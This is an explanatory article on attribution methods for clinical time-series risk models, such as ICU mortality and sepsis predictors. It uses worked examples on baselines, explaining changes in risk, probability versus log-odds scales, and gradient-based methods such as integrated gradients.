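# Explaining a patient's predicted risk by its past measurements: attribution methods for clinical time series and their limits

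## Risk models that read a patient's history, and what an attribution says about them

Clinical risk models use the measurements in a hospital patient's record to estimate how likely the patient is to die or develop a given complication. Many of them take a series of vital signs and laboratory results and update the estimate as new results arrive. An attribution method gives each past measurement a number for its contribution to the estimate, so a doctor who sees that a patient's risk is 40% can also see which measurements that figure is based on.

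The older tools for spotting patients in danger are point scores. Abnormal vital signs often appear a few hours to a few days before a patient deteriorates, so early warning systems check regular observations and alert staff when they cross some limit. The National Early Warning Score, for example, assigns points to heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and a few other signs, and adds them up. In *Machine Learning–Based Early Warning Systems for Clinical Deterioration*, Muralitharan, Nelson and colleagues (2021) pointed out that the total doesn't show trends, so a patient who is recovering can have the same score as one who is getting worse. The score also treats each sign separately, although a fast heart rate means something different in a patient with a fever. Models that learn from past records can pick up trends and combinations, and they tended to be more accurate in studies that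 compared the two approaches. The evidence was limited at the time, however, because 23 of the 24 machine-learning studies in the review were retrospective, meaning that researchers ran the models on old records.

### From scattered readings to a moving risk

A reading is one value of one variable at one time, such as a lactate of 3 mmol/L at 12:00. (Lactate tends to build up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen.) Readings arrive irregularly, and some variables are measured much more often than others. *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs* (Lipton, Kale and Wetzel, 2016) uses records from a children's intensive care unit in Los Angeles, where staff took vital signs about once an hour and ran blood tests about once a day. The difference is larger where bedside monitors feed the record. In the data from the intensive care department in Bern that *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark*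 (Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2021) prepared for machine learning, most vital signs come every 2 minutes and laboratory results every couple of hours at best.

Most models need a regular grid, with one row per time step and one column per variable. Lipton and colleagues divided each stay into hours and averaged the values within each hour; the Bern group used five-minute steps and kept the last value in each. Both methods leave many cells empty. The usual remedy is forward filling, which copies a variable's last measured value into the empty cells that follow. Lipton and colleagues argued that staff measure fast-changing variables often and slow-changing ones seldom, so a value that nobody has rechecked has probably not changed much. Where no earlier value existed, they used the variable's median in the training data.

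Forward filling makes a six-hour-old lactate look like a fresh one. Many models therefore also receive a missingness indicator, a variable that is 1 if a value was filled in and 0 if it was measured. These indicators are informative because clinicians often order a test only when they are worried. Lipton and colleagues trained a network to recognise diagnoses from the indicators alone. It scored 0.841 on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect and quoting each diagnosis's overall frequency scores 0.713. Their best network, which also had the values, scored 0.873. Ten years later, *Missingness-Aware Prior-Data Fitted Network for Irregular Clinical Time-Series* (2026) starts from the same premise, that the gaps in a record are a signal. This complicates explaining such a model, because the risk may respond to the fact that someone ordered a lactate as well as to the result, and filled-in values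 are a separate source of error.

Some models do not fill in missing measurements. *MedFuse* (2025) summarises measurements in two-hour windows and passes on only the values that exist. *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues, 2019) uses a model that receives one laboratory result per step, along with a marker for the test and the time since the previous step.

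*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) names recurrent networks, transformers and hybrids of the two as the dominant model families. A recurrent network processes the record one step at a time, each time updating a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises everything so far. A transformer takes in all the steps together and uses a mechanism called attention to compute how much weight each step gets when it combines them. Newer and larger models do not always predict better. In the 2021 Bern benchmark, an ensemble of decision trees that used only the current step's values predicted circulatory failure better than any of the neural networks, which had the patient's entire history.

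How much history a model can use depends on its lookback window, the span of past readings it takes in for one prediction. Yèche and colleagues started with a window of up to seven days, or 2,016 five-minute steps, and tested how shortening it affected accuracy. For respiratory failure, accuracy eventually fell, although their transformer improved at first. For circulatory failure, neither of the two network types they tested lost accuracy, so the early readings had contributed almost nothing. An attribution cannot give a reading outside the window any share of the predicted risk, and it may give almost none to a three-day-old reading inside the window, however medically important, because the model makes no use of old readings.

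The output is a risk for every time step. Every five minutes, for instance, the circulatory-failure model in the Bern benchmark estimates the risk that failure will begin within the next 12 hours. Failure here means a lactate level above 2 mmol/L together with either low blood pressure or a drug that supports the circulation.

Much of the research uses a few public datasets. The best known is MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-III covers 61,532 admissions between 2001 and 2012, according to *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2024). Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) described its successor in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*. *M3*, a paper on querying the database with language models, reports that the current release covers about 364,600 people and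 94,500 intensive care stays. HiRID, from Bern, has more than 33,000 admissions and 712 variables. A third dataset comes from a 2019 competition on the research platform PhysioNet to predict sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own tissues and organs. Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2020) described the competition in *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*, and *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care* reports that the records cover 40,336 patients from three US hospital systems. MIMIC and HiRID each come from a single hospital, so attribution results on either also reflect that hospital's ordering and charting habits.

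### Why a bare alert is hard to act on

Patients in intensive care are at high risk most of the time. A system that fires whenever risk is high will fire constantly, and staff learn to ignore it. Hardt and colleagues therefore set their alerts to respond to a rise. They assumed that the clinician finishes rounds 12 hours after admission, recomputed the risk of death every two hours until the evening handover, and triggered an alert if the risk had grown at least 1.5-fold and had reached at least 20%. (Explaining such a rise is a somewhat different task from explaining the level.)

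When the alert arrives, the clinician learns that the model rates the patient as worse, but not why. Dozens or hundreds of new events may have entered the record since she last looked. The study included only patients with at least 40 new events, on the grounds that a doctor could read through a shorter list. A printout of all abnormal results would not help much, because critically ill patients nearly always have some, and many are unrelated to the alert.

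*Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* (2018), by Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues in a team led by Google, was an early attempt to show clinicians where to look in a patient's record. The team trained models on 216,221 hospital stays at two US centres. With the model set to catch 80% of deaths, staff at the first centre would have had to examine 7.4 patients for each true case, compared with 14.3 using a conventional score. For one woman with metastatic breast cancer, the model estimated the risk of death at 19.9% a day after admission, while the conventional score gave 9.3%. She died ten days after admission. Her record held 175,639 data points. On a timeline of that record, the researchers marked in red the items the model weighted most, including notes about infected fluid around the lungs, antibiotics, and a nursing assessment of her risk of pressure ulcers.

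The picture is persuasive, but it shows only one patient. The highlights came from separate models, each handling one type of data, so they can't be added up to 19.9%. A red mark also doesn't show whether an item raised or lowered the predicted risk. Rajkomar and colleagues called the case a proof of concept and left its clinical usefulness to further research.

### Attribution and the terms around it

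*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gave the definition of attribution that much later work builds on. Let $F$ be the model, $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ the patient's record, and $x'$ a second record used for comparison. An attribution is a list with one number $a_i$ for each entry $x_i$ of the record. That number measures how much the entry raises or lowers the model's output $F(x)$ when $x'$ serves as the comparison. For a time series, the list becomes a grid with one number for each variable at each time.

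The comparison record $x'$ is the reference input, which papers usually call the baseline. The definition needs one because crediting or blaming a measurement implies a comparison. Saying that a lactate of 3 raised the risk means that the risk would have been lower with some other lactate, and whether that is true depends on the other value chosen. For photographs, a black image is a natural choice. A patient has no equivalent blank state, because zero is not a neutral value for a measurement such as heart rate.

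Many methods also satisfy completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the two predictions:

$$\sum_i a_i = F(x) - F(x').$$

Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, give an example in which the average risk is 10% and a patient's risk is 15%. Age contributes +2 percentage points, blood pressure +4 and current medication −1, which add up to the 5-point difference. This attribution is signed, so it shows that medication lowered the estimate. An unsigned method would give only the sizes 2, 4 and 1, and a reader could not tell which factors raised the estimate and which lowered it. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, observe that most recent methods designed for time series are unsigned, although users typically want to know what pushed a prediction up.

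An attribution of this kind concerns one prediction for one patient. It is easy to confuse with a ranking of variables across a whole population, which many medical papers show as a bar chart. One common way to produce such a ranking is to shuffle each variable's values among all patients and measure how much accuracy the model loses. Lactate may well rank first. The ranking is useful for auditing the model, but it doesn't show whether higher lactate raises or lowers the predicted risk, or whether lactate contributed to a particular patient's alert.

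Faithfulness is how well an attribution reflects what the model responds to, while plausibility is how sensible it looks to a clinician. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for keeping the two separate. They gave the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A convincing explanation that does not match how the model arrived at its forecast leaves the judge worse off than one that looks odd. They concluded that human opinion should play no part in tests of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. Clinical work has begun to follow this advice. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) measures faithfulness by altering the input, and separately measures plausibility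 by checking whether the top-ranked readings are severe according to an established score of organ failure.

### A patient with two measured variables

A small invented model makes these terms concrete. It uses only the latest lactate and the latest heart rate. Let $L$ be lactate minus 1 (in mmol/L) and let $H$ be (heart rate minus 80)/20, so that both are zero for an unremarkable patient. The model computes the log-odds of death, that is, the logarithm of the risk divided by one minus the risk:

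$$\text{log-odds} = -3 + 0.5L + 0.5H + 0.5LH.$$

The patient has a lactate of 3 and a heart rate of 120, so $L = 2$ and $H = 2$. The reference patient has a lactate of 1 and a heart rate of 80. The two remaining cases are mixed, with one measurement from the patient and the other from the reference patient.

| Lactate (mmol/L) | Heart rate (per minute) | Log-odds | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
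| 1 | 80 | −3 | 4.7% |
| 3 | 80 | −2 | 11.9% |
| 1 | 120 | −2 | 11.9% |
| 3 | 120 | 1 | 73.1% |

The formula is short enough that anyone can check an explanation against the model. Many clinicians would find it plausible if an attribution assigned the 73% risk entirely to lactate, since a raised lactate is a familiar warning sign. But that attribution would be unfaithful to the model, because the risk drops to 12% when the heart rate is returned to 80. For the patient in the third row, lactate should receive no attribution, even if it ranks high across the population, because its value is the same as the reference.

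Completeness requires the attributions for the patient in the last row to sum to 1 − (−3) = 4 on the log-odds scale, but it does not determine how to divide that total between lactate and heart rate. Raising only lactate from its reference value adds 1, and raising only heart rate also adds 1. The other 2 come from the interaction term $0.5LH$, which is zero unless both variables differ from their reference values. Working backwards from the patient's values does not determine the split either. The log-odds fall by 3 if lactate returns to 1 while heart rate stays at 120, and also by 3 if heart rate returns to 80 while lactate stays at 3. These changes sum to 6, which is more than the required 4.

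Each change alone raises the risk by about 7 percentage points, out of a total rise of 68. Even without the $LH$ term, the two effects would not add up in percentage points, because the conversion from log-odds to risk is nonlinear.

An even split, 2 for lactate and 2 for heart rate, looks fair here only because the two variables play identical roles in the formula and have the same value. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a case without that symmetry. A function returns the smaller of two inputs, which both start at 0 and end at 1 and 3, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Their own method, integrated gradients, attributes all of that rise to the first input, while the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, attributes half to each. Both answers satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either one is "somewhat subjective".

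## Choosing what to explain: the risk itself or its latest change

At noon, the patient in the worked example has a lactate of 3, a heart rate of 120 and a 73% risk of death. Suppose that at 08:00 the lactate was already 3 but the heart rate was 80, so the log-odds were −2 and the risk was 12%. A doctor who opens the record at noon may want to know why the risk is high or why it has risen since the morning, and these questions have different answers.

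To explain the level, an attribution method compares the noon readings with those of the reference patient. As before, an even split of the 4 units of log-odds assigns 2 to each variable. To explain the rise, the method compares the noon readings with the patient's own readings at 08:00. The difference is then 3 units, and heart rate gets all of them because lactate hasn't changed.

| Question | Reference input | Lactate | Heart rate | Total |
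|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why is the risk high? | Reference patient (lactate 1, heart rate 80) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Why did it rise? | Same patient at 08:00 (lactate 3, heart rate 80) | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The rise in risk depended on lactate, even though lactate's attribution is zero. The two variables interact, so the heart rate raised the risk this much only because the lactate was already high. A doctor who saw the patient at 08:00 knows about the lactate and mainly needs to know what has changed since. A colleague who takes over at noon doesn't know about the lactate and would learn more from an explanation of the risk itself.

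The same risk can also mean different things depending on what came before. In *Delta-XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025) point out that a sepsis risk of 50% is good news if it was 90% earlier and alarming if it was 10%. They describe a patient whose risk climbs from 10% to 90% and then falls to 70%. An attribution for the 70% would still list the readings that make the patient look ill, but the clinician wants to know what has improved.

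### A rise since the last look

Hardt and colleagues considered a clinician who last reviewed the record at time $t_0$ and receives an alert at time $t_1$. The task is to attribute the rise in risk between those times to a few readings. Readings that lowered the risk don't help explain the rise. Some inputs make poor explanations even though they help the model predict. For example, doctors give norepinephrine to patients in shock, so the drug is associated with a high risk of death even though it reduces that risk. The team therefore limited its explanations to about 40 vital signs and laboratory tests.

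Their simplest remedy is a time restriction, which keeps the attributions of readings taken after $t_0$ and sets all others to zero. This excludes old readings from the explanation, but a new reading can repeat an old one. If the heart rate has been 120 at every check since yesterday, the latest 120 contributes to a high risk without explaining any rise in it.

A better remedy is to change the reference input. The reference matches the patient's actual record up to $t_0$, then repeats each variable's last value from before $t_0$. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a temperature of 99°F at noon, 100.1 at 1 pm, 100.2 at 2 pm and 100.9 at 3 pm. To explain the change in risk between 1:30 pm ($t_0$) and 3 pm, the reference is 99, 100.1, 100.1 and 100.1. Only the last two readings differ from it, by 0.1 and 0.8 degrees, so only they can receive attribution.

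The reference keeps the original measurement times, so the comparison leaves out the effect of deciding to measure. If the risk rose partly because a worried doctor ordered three lactate tests in a row, the reference also contains three lactate tests, and that part of the rise is not attributed to any reading. The attributions therefore add up to the current risk minus the risk the model would give now if all values had stayed the same since $t_0$. This second risk can differ from the risk at $t_0$. A test first ordered after $t_0$ has no earlier value to repeat, so it needs a substitute, such as a typical value.

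One of their patients, whose predicted risk had risen from 62.3% to 86.2% with presumed sepsis, shows how the carried-forward reference can pick out recent changes. The method highlighted a diastolic blood pressure of 55 mmHg, a mean pressure of 74 mmHg and a low urine output. The two pressures were only somewhat low, but they had been 72 and 95 mmHg for hours before. Another method, which scored each value by how much more common its range is among patients who died, highlighted a temperature of 102.8°F, a low urine output and an oxygen saturation of 100%. These values stand out more, but all three variables had been abnormal earlier too, and the saturation had not changed. Hardt and colleagues suspect that the saturation scored highly because patients on ventilators often have such values.

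Another option is to credit each reading with the change in risk when it arrives. If the model takes in one reading at a time, these changes add up exactly to the rise from $t_0$ to $t_1$, and later readings never alter them. But the credit depends on the order in which the readings arrive. Starting from the reference patient in the worked example, a lactate of 3 that arrives first gets 1 unit of log-odds, and a heart rate of 120 that follows gets 3. If the heart rate arrives first, it gets 1 and the lactate gets 3. The changes are also noisy, so Hardt and colleagues retrained the model with a penalty on abrupt changes in risk.

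### Subtracting two predictions

Kim and colleagues offer a more general recipe. Let $f$ be the model, $W$ the length of its lookback window, and $T_1$ and $T_2$ the earlier and later times. They wrap the model in a new function that runs it twice and subtracts the results:

$$g(X) = f(X_{T_2-W+1:T_2}) - f(X_{T_1-W+1:T_1}).$$

Here $X$ contains every reading in either window. $g$ outputs the change in prediction, so a method built to explain single predictions can explain the change by treating $g$ as the model. Of the 14 methods adapted this way, ten needed no alteration and four needed small ones. The two times must be less than one window apart, because otherwise the windows share no readings.

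Every pair of times requires a new computation. Explaining the two predictions separately and subtracting their attributions is valid only if both explanations use the same reference input and the method is linear in the model, meaning that the attribution for a difference between two functions equals the difference between their attributions. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are linear in this sense, but Dynamask, which learns a separate mask over the readings for each prediction, is not. Kim and colleagues tested Dynamask by removing the 50 readings it ranked highest and measuring how far the predicted change moved. It moved by 11.72 thousandths when they applied Dynamask to $g$, and by 0.14 thousandths when they subtracted two separate masks.

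Even a valid subtraction can attribute part of a rise in risk to a measurement that didn't change. The 08:00 prediction is 1 unit higher than the reference patient's, all of it from lactate. The noon prediction is 4 units higher, with 2 from lactate and 2 from heart rate. Subtracting the 08:00 attributions from the noon ones gives lactate 1 and heart rate 2, whereas comparing noon directly with 08:00 gave lactate 0 and heart rate 3. Both pairs add up to the rise of 3. Lactate gains a unit in the subtraction because the faster heart rate increased the effect of the unchanged lactate on the prediction.

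Readings also change position as the lookback window moves forward, and the oldest ones drop out. For methods that are linear and complete and use a fixed reference, Kim and colleagues proved that the prediction change splits exactly into three parts:

- the attributions of newly arrived readings
- the shifts in attribution of readings that are in both windows
- the old attributions of readings that have left the window, with the sign reversed.

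For example, suppose a model with a two-reading window computes its score as 0.3 times the latest reading plus 0.1 times the previous one. The reference is zero for both readings. If the readings arrive in the order 2, 1, 4, the score is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 after the second reading and 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.3 after the third.

| Reading | Earlier attribution | Later attribution | Share of the change |
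|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (leaves the window) | 0.2 | – | −0.2 |
| 1 (moves from latest to previous) | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| 4 (new) | – | 1.2 | +1.2 |
| Total | 0.5 | 1.3 | +0.8 |

A time restriction would keep only the new reading's contribution of 1.2, which is more than the entire change of 0.8. The remaining −0.4 comes from older readings that lost weight. Because older readings can lose weight, a patient's risk can change between two updates without a new measurement.

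The carried-forward reference replaces the 4 with a 1, which gives a score of 0.4, so the new reading's contribution is now 1.3 − 0.4 = 0.9. This comparison leaves out the other −0.1, which is the effect of the window moving on. *DeltaSHAP* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) also compares the current prediction with one that lacks the newest readings and fills the gaps by carrying earlier values forward, so it would explain 0.9 here as well. That is sensible for someone who wants to know how much the new result matters, but explaining why the displayed score went from 0.5 to 1.3 requires the three-part split.

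### Probability or log-odds

Screens usually show risk as a percentage, but many models add up their inputs in log-odds, and an attribution can use either scale. Log-odds make the arithmetic simpler. In a logistic regression without interaction terms, each variable adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, whatever the values of the other variables. In percentage points, the same contribution varies with the starting risk. For example, adding one unit of log-odds raises a risk of 4.7% to 11.9%, and a risk of 50% to 73%.

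Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, derived attributions on both scales for such a model with two independent variables. On the log-odds scale, a variable's attribution depends only on its own value and average. On the probability scale, it also depends on the other variable's value and on how much both variables vary in the population. If both of a person's values are exactly average, their attributions are zero on the log-odds scale but generally not on the probability scale. Changing the scale can also change which variable matters most and whether a variable raises or lowers the prediction.

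A third possible target is the alert, which is a yes-or-no decision. Kumar and Chandran found that attributions for such a decision jump at the threshold. Two almost identical patients can therefore get very different explanations if one is just above the threshold and the other just below.

An example in *How a squashing function can effect feature importance*, from the documentation for the popular attribution library SHAP, shows why rankings of variables change when a score is converted to a probability. One variable adds 1 to the score and another adds 100. Starting from a score of 0, or a probability of 50%, the first raises the probability by 23 percentage points and the second by almost 50, so a hundredfold difference shrinks to about twofold. The ranking of variables also changed with the scale in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), which recommends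 probability for communicating findings and describes log-odds as the model's natural output.

Versnjak, Welte and colleagues (2026), in *Odds-Structured Distributional Regression for Interpretable Time-to-Event Prediction*, favour log-odds because contributions add up on that scale and it is already familiar in clinical risk modelling. Log-odds work less well for explaining a change in risk, because a rise from 1% to 3% and a rise from 50% to 75% are both about 1.1 units, although few clinicians would treat them alike. Hardt and colleagues' alert rule avoids this problem by requiring a minimum risk as well as a minimum increase.

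The evidence on which scale gives more faithful attributions comes from image classifiers, and it conflicts. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024), almost every method did worse on the final probabilities than on the raw scores from which the network computes them. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), the proposed method did worse on raw scores than on probabilities in all nine combinations of dataset and model. Neither result carries over directly to a hospital model with one outcome, because a single log-odds value determines the patient's risk, while an image classifier's probability for one class depends on the raw scores of all classes. For such a hospital model, it is reasonable to compute attributions in log-odds and show the earlier and current risk in percent beside them.

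### Single readings, whole variables or time intervals

The finest unit of explanation is one cell of the model's input grid. In the Bern data, the grid for one prediction has 231 variables at 2,016 five-minute steps, or 465,696 cells. The model makes a new prediction every five minutes, and each prediction has its own attribution map. In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) compared the maps for adjacent steps in two patients in circulatory failure. The maps differed substantially, although the patients had presumably changed little in five minutes. Yadav and Subbian found no clear rule for combining the maps, whether by averaging them or by merging them over a rolling window.

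Two patients are a small sample, and an unstable map isn't necessarily wrong. Many of the maps assigned nearly all of the attribution to the current step. If the model relies on the newest values, a faithful map has to shift every five minutes, but a clinician would still learn very little from it about how the patient got into this state.

If lactate is measured every two hours, forward filling puts each measurement in 24 five-minute cells. It makes sense to add the attributions of those cells and report one number for the measurement rather than one for each cell. Otherwise, copied values can look like new information. Kim and colleagues describe a patient whose risk rises from 80% to 85% at a step where every value is a copy. Standard methods attribute the rise to the copies because models tend to emphasise recent inputs, but the real cause is the delayed effect of earlier measurements.

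Whole variables are even coarser units, and they fit how clinicians describe a patient's problem, such as the blood pressure or the kidneys. *DynSurvX* (Nguyen and Guilloux, 2026) combines variables with time intervals. It first treats each variable's entire history as one unit and keeps the variables with a large enough share. Then, starting from the full history of each remaining variable, it repeatedly halves the intervals that matter most. Across three datasets, this took 41–80% less computing time than a method that scores intervals for all variables, which helps when every new measurement calls for a new explanation.

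The first stage may discard a variable with a brief but strong effect. A variable that raised the prediction early and lowered it later could also end up with a total near zero. Nguyen and Guilloux acknowledge the first problem. When they varied the cut-off on data from patients with a chronic liver disease, the results barely changed, but they still advise repeating this check, especially where measurements are sparse. Their importance scores are unsigned, so they show when a variable influenced the prediction but not whether it raised or lowered it.

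Hardt and colleagues still ranked single readings, but allowed only one per test and showed the top three. This prevents three consecutive temperatures from filling the list, but near-duplicates can still appear. For the sepsis patient, two of the three readings were diastolic and mean blood pressure, which largely measure the same thing.

### How far ahead the prediction looks

A model that predicts death within 24 hours may respond more to a falling blood pressure, while one that predicts death within a year may respond more to age and chronic disease in the same record. An explanation is therefore incomplete unless it states the prediction horizon, the period the risk refers to.

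Versnjak and colleagues built a model that can explain every horizon at once. For events such as death or repeat surgery, it computes the log-odds that the event happens by time $t$ as

$$L(x,t) = z_1(x) + z_2(x)\,\ln(t/t_0),$$

where $x$ is the patient's data, $t_0$ is a chosen central horizon (not the clinician's last look), and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the network's two outputs. A variable needs only two attributions, one for each output, and the formula combines them for any horizon. Suppose $t_0$ is one day and a variable contributes +1 to $z_1$ and −0.5 to $z_2$. It then adds 1 unit to the log-odds of death within a day, but almost nothing to the log-odds of death within a week, because ln 7 is about 1.95 and 1 − 0.5 × 1.95 ≈ 0.03.

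Some choices of target make less difference. Nguyen and Guilloux explained both a patient's expected survival time up to a fixed limit and the median remaining survival time, and found broadly similar patterns wherever the median was well defined. Both targets summarise the same predicted survival curve. Two time horizons correspond to different points on that curve, and a variable can matter at one but not the other.

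## Computing attributions from the model's gradients

To train a neural network, software computes how the output responds to a small change in each of the network's internal weights. The same calculation can show how the predicted risk responds to a small change in each reading. This rate of change is the gradient, and it is the simplest attribution. For a risk $p_{t_1}$ predicted at time $t_1$ and a reading $x_t$ from an earlier time $t$, it is

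$$a_t = \frac{\partial p_{t_1}}{\partial x_t}.$$

One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every cell of the input grid, so the method takes little compute even for very large records.

In the worked example, the derivative of the log-odds with respect to $L$ is $0.5 + 0.5H$. For the patient with $H = 2$ this is 1.5, so another 1 mmol/L of lactate would add 1.5 to the log-odds. The derivative with respect to $H$ is also 1.5, but $H$ rises by 1 only for every 20 heartbeats per minute, so the gradient is 0.075 per beat per minute. A ranking by raw gradients therefore depends on the units of measurement. Multiplying each gradient by the reading's distance from its reference value removes this dependence and gives 3 for each variable. The total of 6 exceeds the actual rise of 4 in the log-odds because the gradient of 1.5 holds at the patient's current values, and lactate has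 a weaker effect at lower heart rates.

### Saturation and fading memory

The gradient can be close to zero for a reading that made a large difference. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a patient whose temperature has risen from 98°F to 102°F. At 102°F a small change may hardly affect the risk, but on the way up the temperature passed the fever threshold of 100.4°F. Suppose the risk follows a steep S-curve in the temperature $T$:

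$$\text{risk} = \text{sigmoid}(4(T - 100.4)), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The predicted risk is almost 0 at 98°F and 0.998 at 102°F. The gradient at 102°F is about 0.007 per degree. Multiplying it by the four-degree rise gives 0.03, but the risk rose by almost 1. The curve is steep only near the threshold, where the gradient reaches 1 per degree.

This flattening is called saturation. On the probability scale it is worst for the sickest patients, because the gradient of a probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the log-odds, and $p(1-p)$ shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches 100%. Working in log-odds removes this source of saturation. In the fever example, the log-odds are $4(T - 100.4)$, with a gradient of 4 at every temperature. But units inside a network can also saturate, and changing the output scale does not prevent that. Sundararajan and colleagues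 define a requirement called sensitivity, which says that if a record and its reference differ in one reading and get different predictions, that reading must receive a nonzero attribution. Plain gradients do not meet this requirement wherever the model's response is flat.

Old readings raise a different problem, which Hardt and colleagues worked out for a simplified recurrent model. Its hidden state $h_t$ and risk score $p_t$ follow

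$$h_t = Ah_{t-1} + Bx_t, \qquad p_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h_t\rVert^2.$$

The matrix $A$ carries the old state forward and $B$ adds the new reading. Let $k = t_1 - t$ be the number of steps between a reading and the prediction. Applying the update $k$ more times after step $t$ multiplies everything in $h_t$ by $A$ each time, so

$$h_{t_1} = A^{k+1}h_{t-1} + A^kBx_t + (\text{terms from later readings}).$$

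Only the middle term contains $x_t$. Since the derivative of $p_{t_1}$ with respect to $h_{t_1}$ is $h_{t_1}^\top$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial p_{t_1}}{\partial x_t} = h_{t_1}^\top A^k B.$$

The gradient for a reading contains $A$ raised to the power of the reading's age in steps. If the state is a single number, 24 steps of age multiply the gradient by about 0.005 when $A = 0.8$ and by about 80 when $A = 1.2$. These gradients therefore tend to be largest for either very recent or very old readings.

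Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a common kind of recurrent network, reduce the problem but do not remove it. An LSTM has a forget gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of its memory it keeps at each step. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) shows that the gradient for an early input shrinks as these gate values are multiplied together across steps. If a gate value stays at 0.9, about 0.6% of the gradient remains after 48 steps.

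A tiny gradient for an old reading can be correct. In the linear model with $A = 0.8$, the old reading has lost its influence. The method fails when early readings matter and their gradients don't show it. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) tested this with artificial data whose informative values came early, in the middle or late. With an LSTM trained in the usual way, gradients identified the informative values better the later they came. A modified training procedure removed this bias, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain a model already running in a hospital.

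### Integrated gradients

Saturation has a remedy that leaves the model alone. Instead of taking the gradient only at the patient's record $x$, integrated gradients moves in a straight line from the reference input $x'$ to $x$ and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the record changes from the reference to the patient's record. In the fever example, the path from 98°F to 102°F crosses the steep part of the curve, so temperature's attribution is the full rise of nearly 1.

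Completeness follows from the chain rule. As $\alpha$ increases, each reading moves at the constant rate $x_i - x_i'$, so the prediction changes at the rate

$$\frac{dF}{d\alpha} = \sum_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x_i - x_i').$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $F(x) - F(x')$. Integrating the right side gives the sum of the attributions.

For the patient with two measured variables, the path from the reference patient is $L = 2\alpha$, $H = 2\alpha$. The gradient for lactate is $0.5 + 0.5H = 0.5 + \alpha$, which climbs from 0.5 to 1.5 along the path and averages 1. Therefore

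$$\text{IG}_L = 2\int_0^1 (0.5 + \alpha)\,d\alpha = 2,$$

and heart rate also gets 2, for a total of 4. The method does not need equal values to produce an answer. If the heart rate were 100 instead of 120, then $H = 1$ and the log-odds would be 2.5 units above the reference. Lactate would get 1.5 and heart rate 1. In both cases each variable gets its own separate effect plus half of the interaction. The attributions don't reveal that there was an interaction, a limitation that Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge.

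The straight line is one of many possible paths, all of which satisfy completeness. For example, a path that first raises lactate from 1 to 3 and then raises the heart rate attributes 1 to lactate and 3 to heart rate, the same result as crediting readings in order of arrival. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that only the straight line always treats interchangeable variables equally, meaning variables that have the same values and can be swapped without changing the model's output. The theorem compares only single paths, and averaging over several paths can satisfy the same requirements. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that proofs of this kind fix the class of methods and the path in advance. The symmetry argument is also rather weak for clinical records, since a model that tracks time rarely treats two readings as interchangeable.

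Software replaces the integral with an average over points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximate the integral to within 5%, though a highly nonlinear translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend comparing the sum of the attributions with the difference between the two predictions, and adding points if the two values differ. With 20 points, the worked example gives 2.05 for each variable instead of 2.

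Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith (2025), in *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution*, used 20 points to explain an LSTM that predicts death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. Their reference input is a record of zeros, because the network has a masking layer that treats zeros as absent measurements. But such a layer normally skips an hour only if every input in it is exactly zero, so the prediction can jump as soon as the path leaves the reference. The proof of completeness assumes a continuous model, and the attributions would miss any such jump, though the recommended sum check would reveal it.

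### Starting from the patient's earlier readings

Hardt and colleagues' temporal integrated gradients explains a rise since the clinician's last look at time $t_0$ by starting the path from the carried-forward record instead of from zeros. In the worked example, the path from 08:00 to noon keeps $L$ at 2 while $H$ goes from 0 to 2. The gradient for heart rate is 1.5 along the whole path, so heart rate gets $1.5 \times 2 = 3$ units, the same as before.

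The new starting point deals with saturation but not with fading memory. In the simplified recurrent model, the hidden state moves in a straight line when the inputs do, so its average along the path is the midpoint between the states for the reference record $b$ and the actual record $x$. The averaged gradient for a reading $k$ steps back is

$$\left(\frac{h_{t_1}[b] + h_{t_1}[x]}{2}\right)^\top A^k B,$$

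with the same power of $A$ as before. Within a 12-hour gap between two looks at the record, a result from the first hour can still end up with much less than one from the last hour. Whether that is a fault depends again on whether the model itself has stopped using the earlier result.

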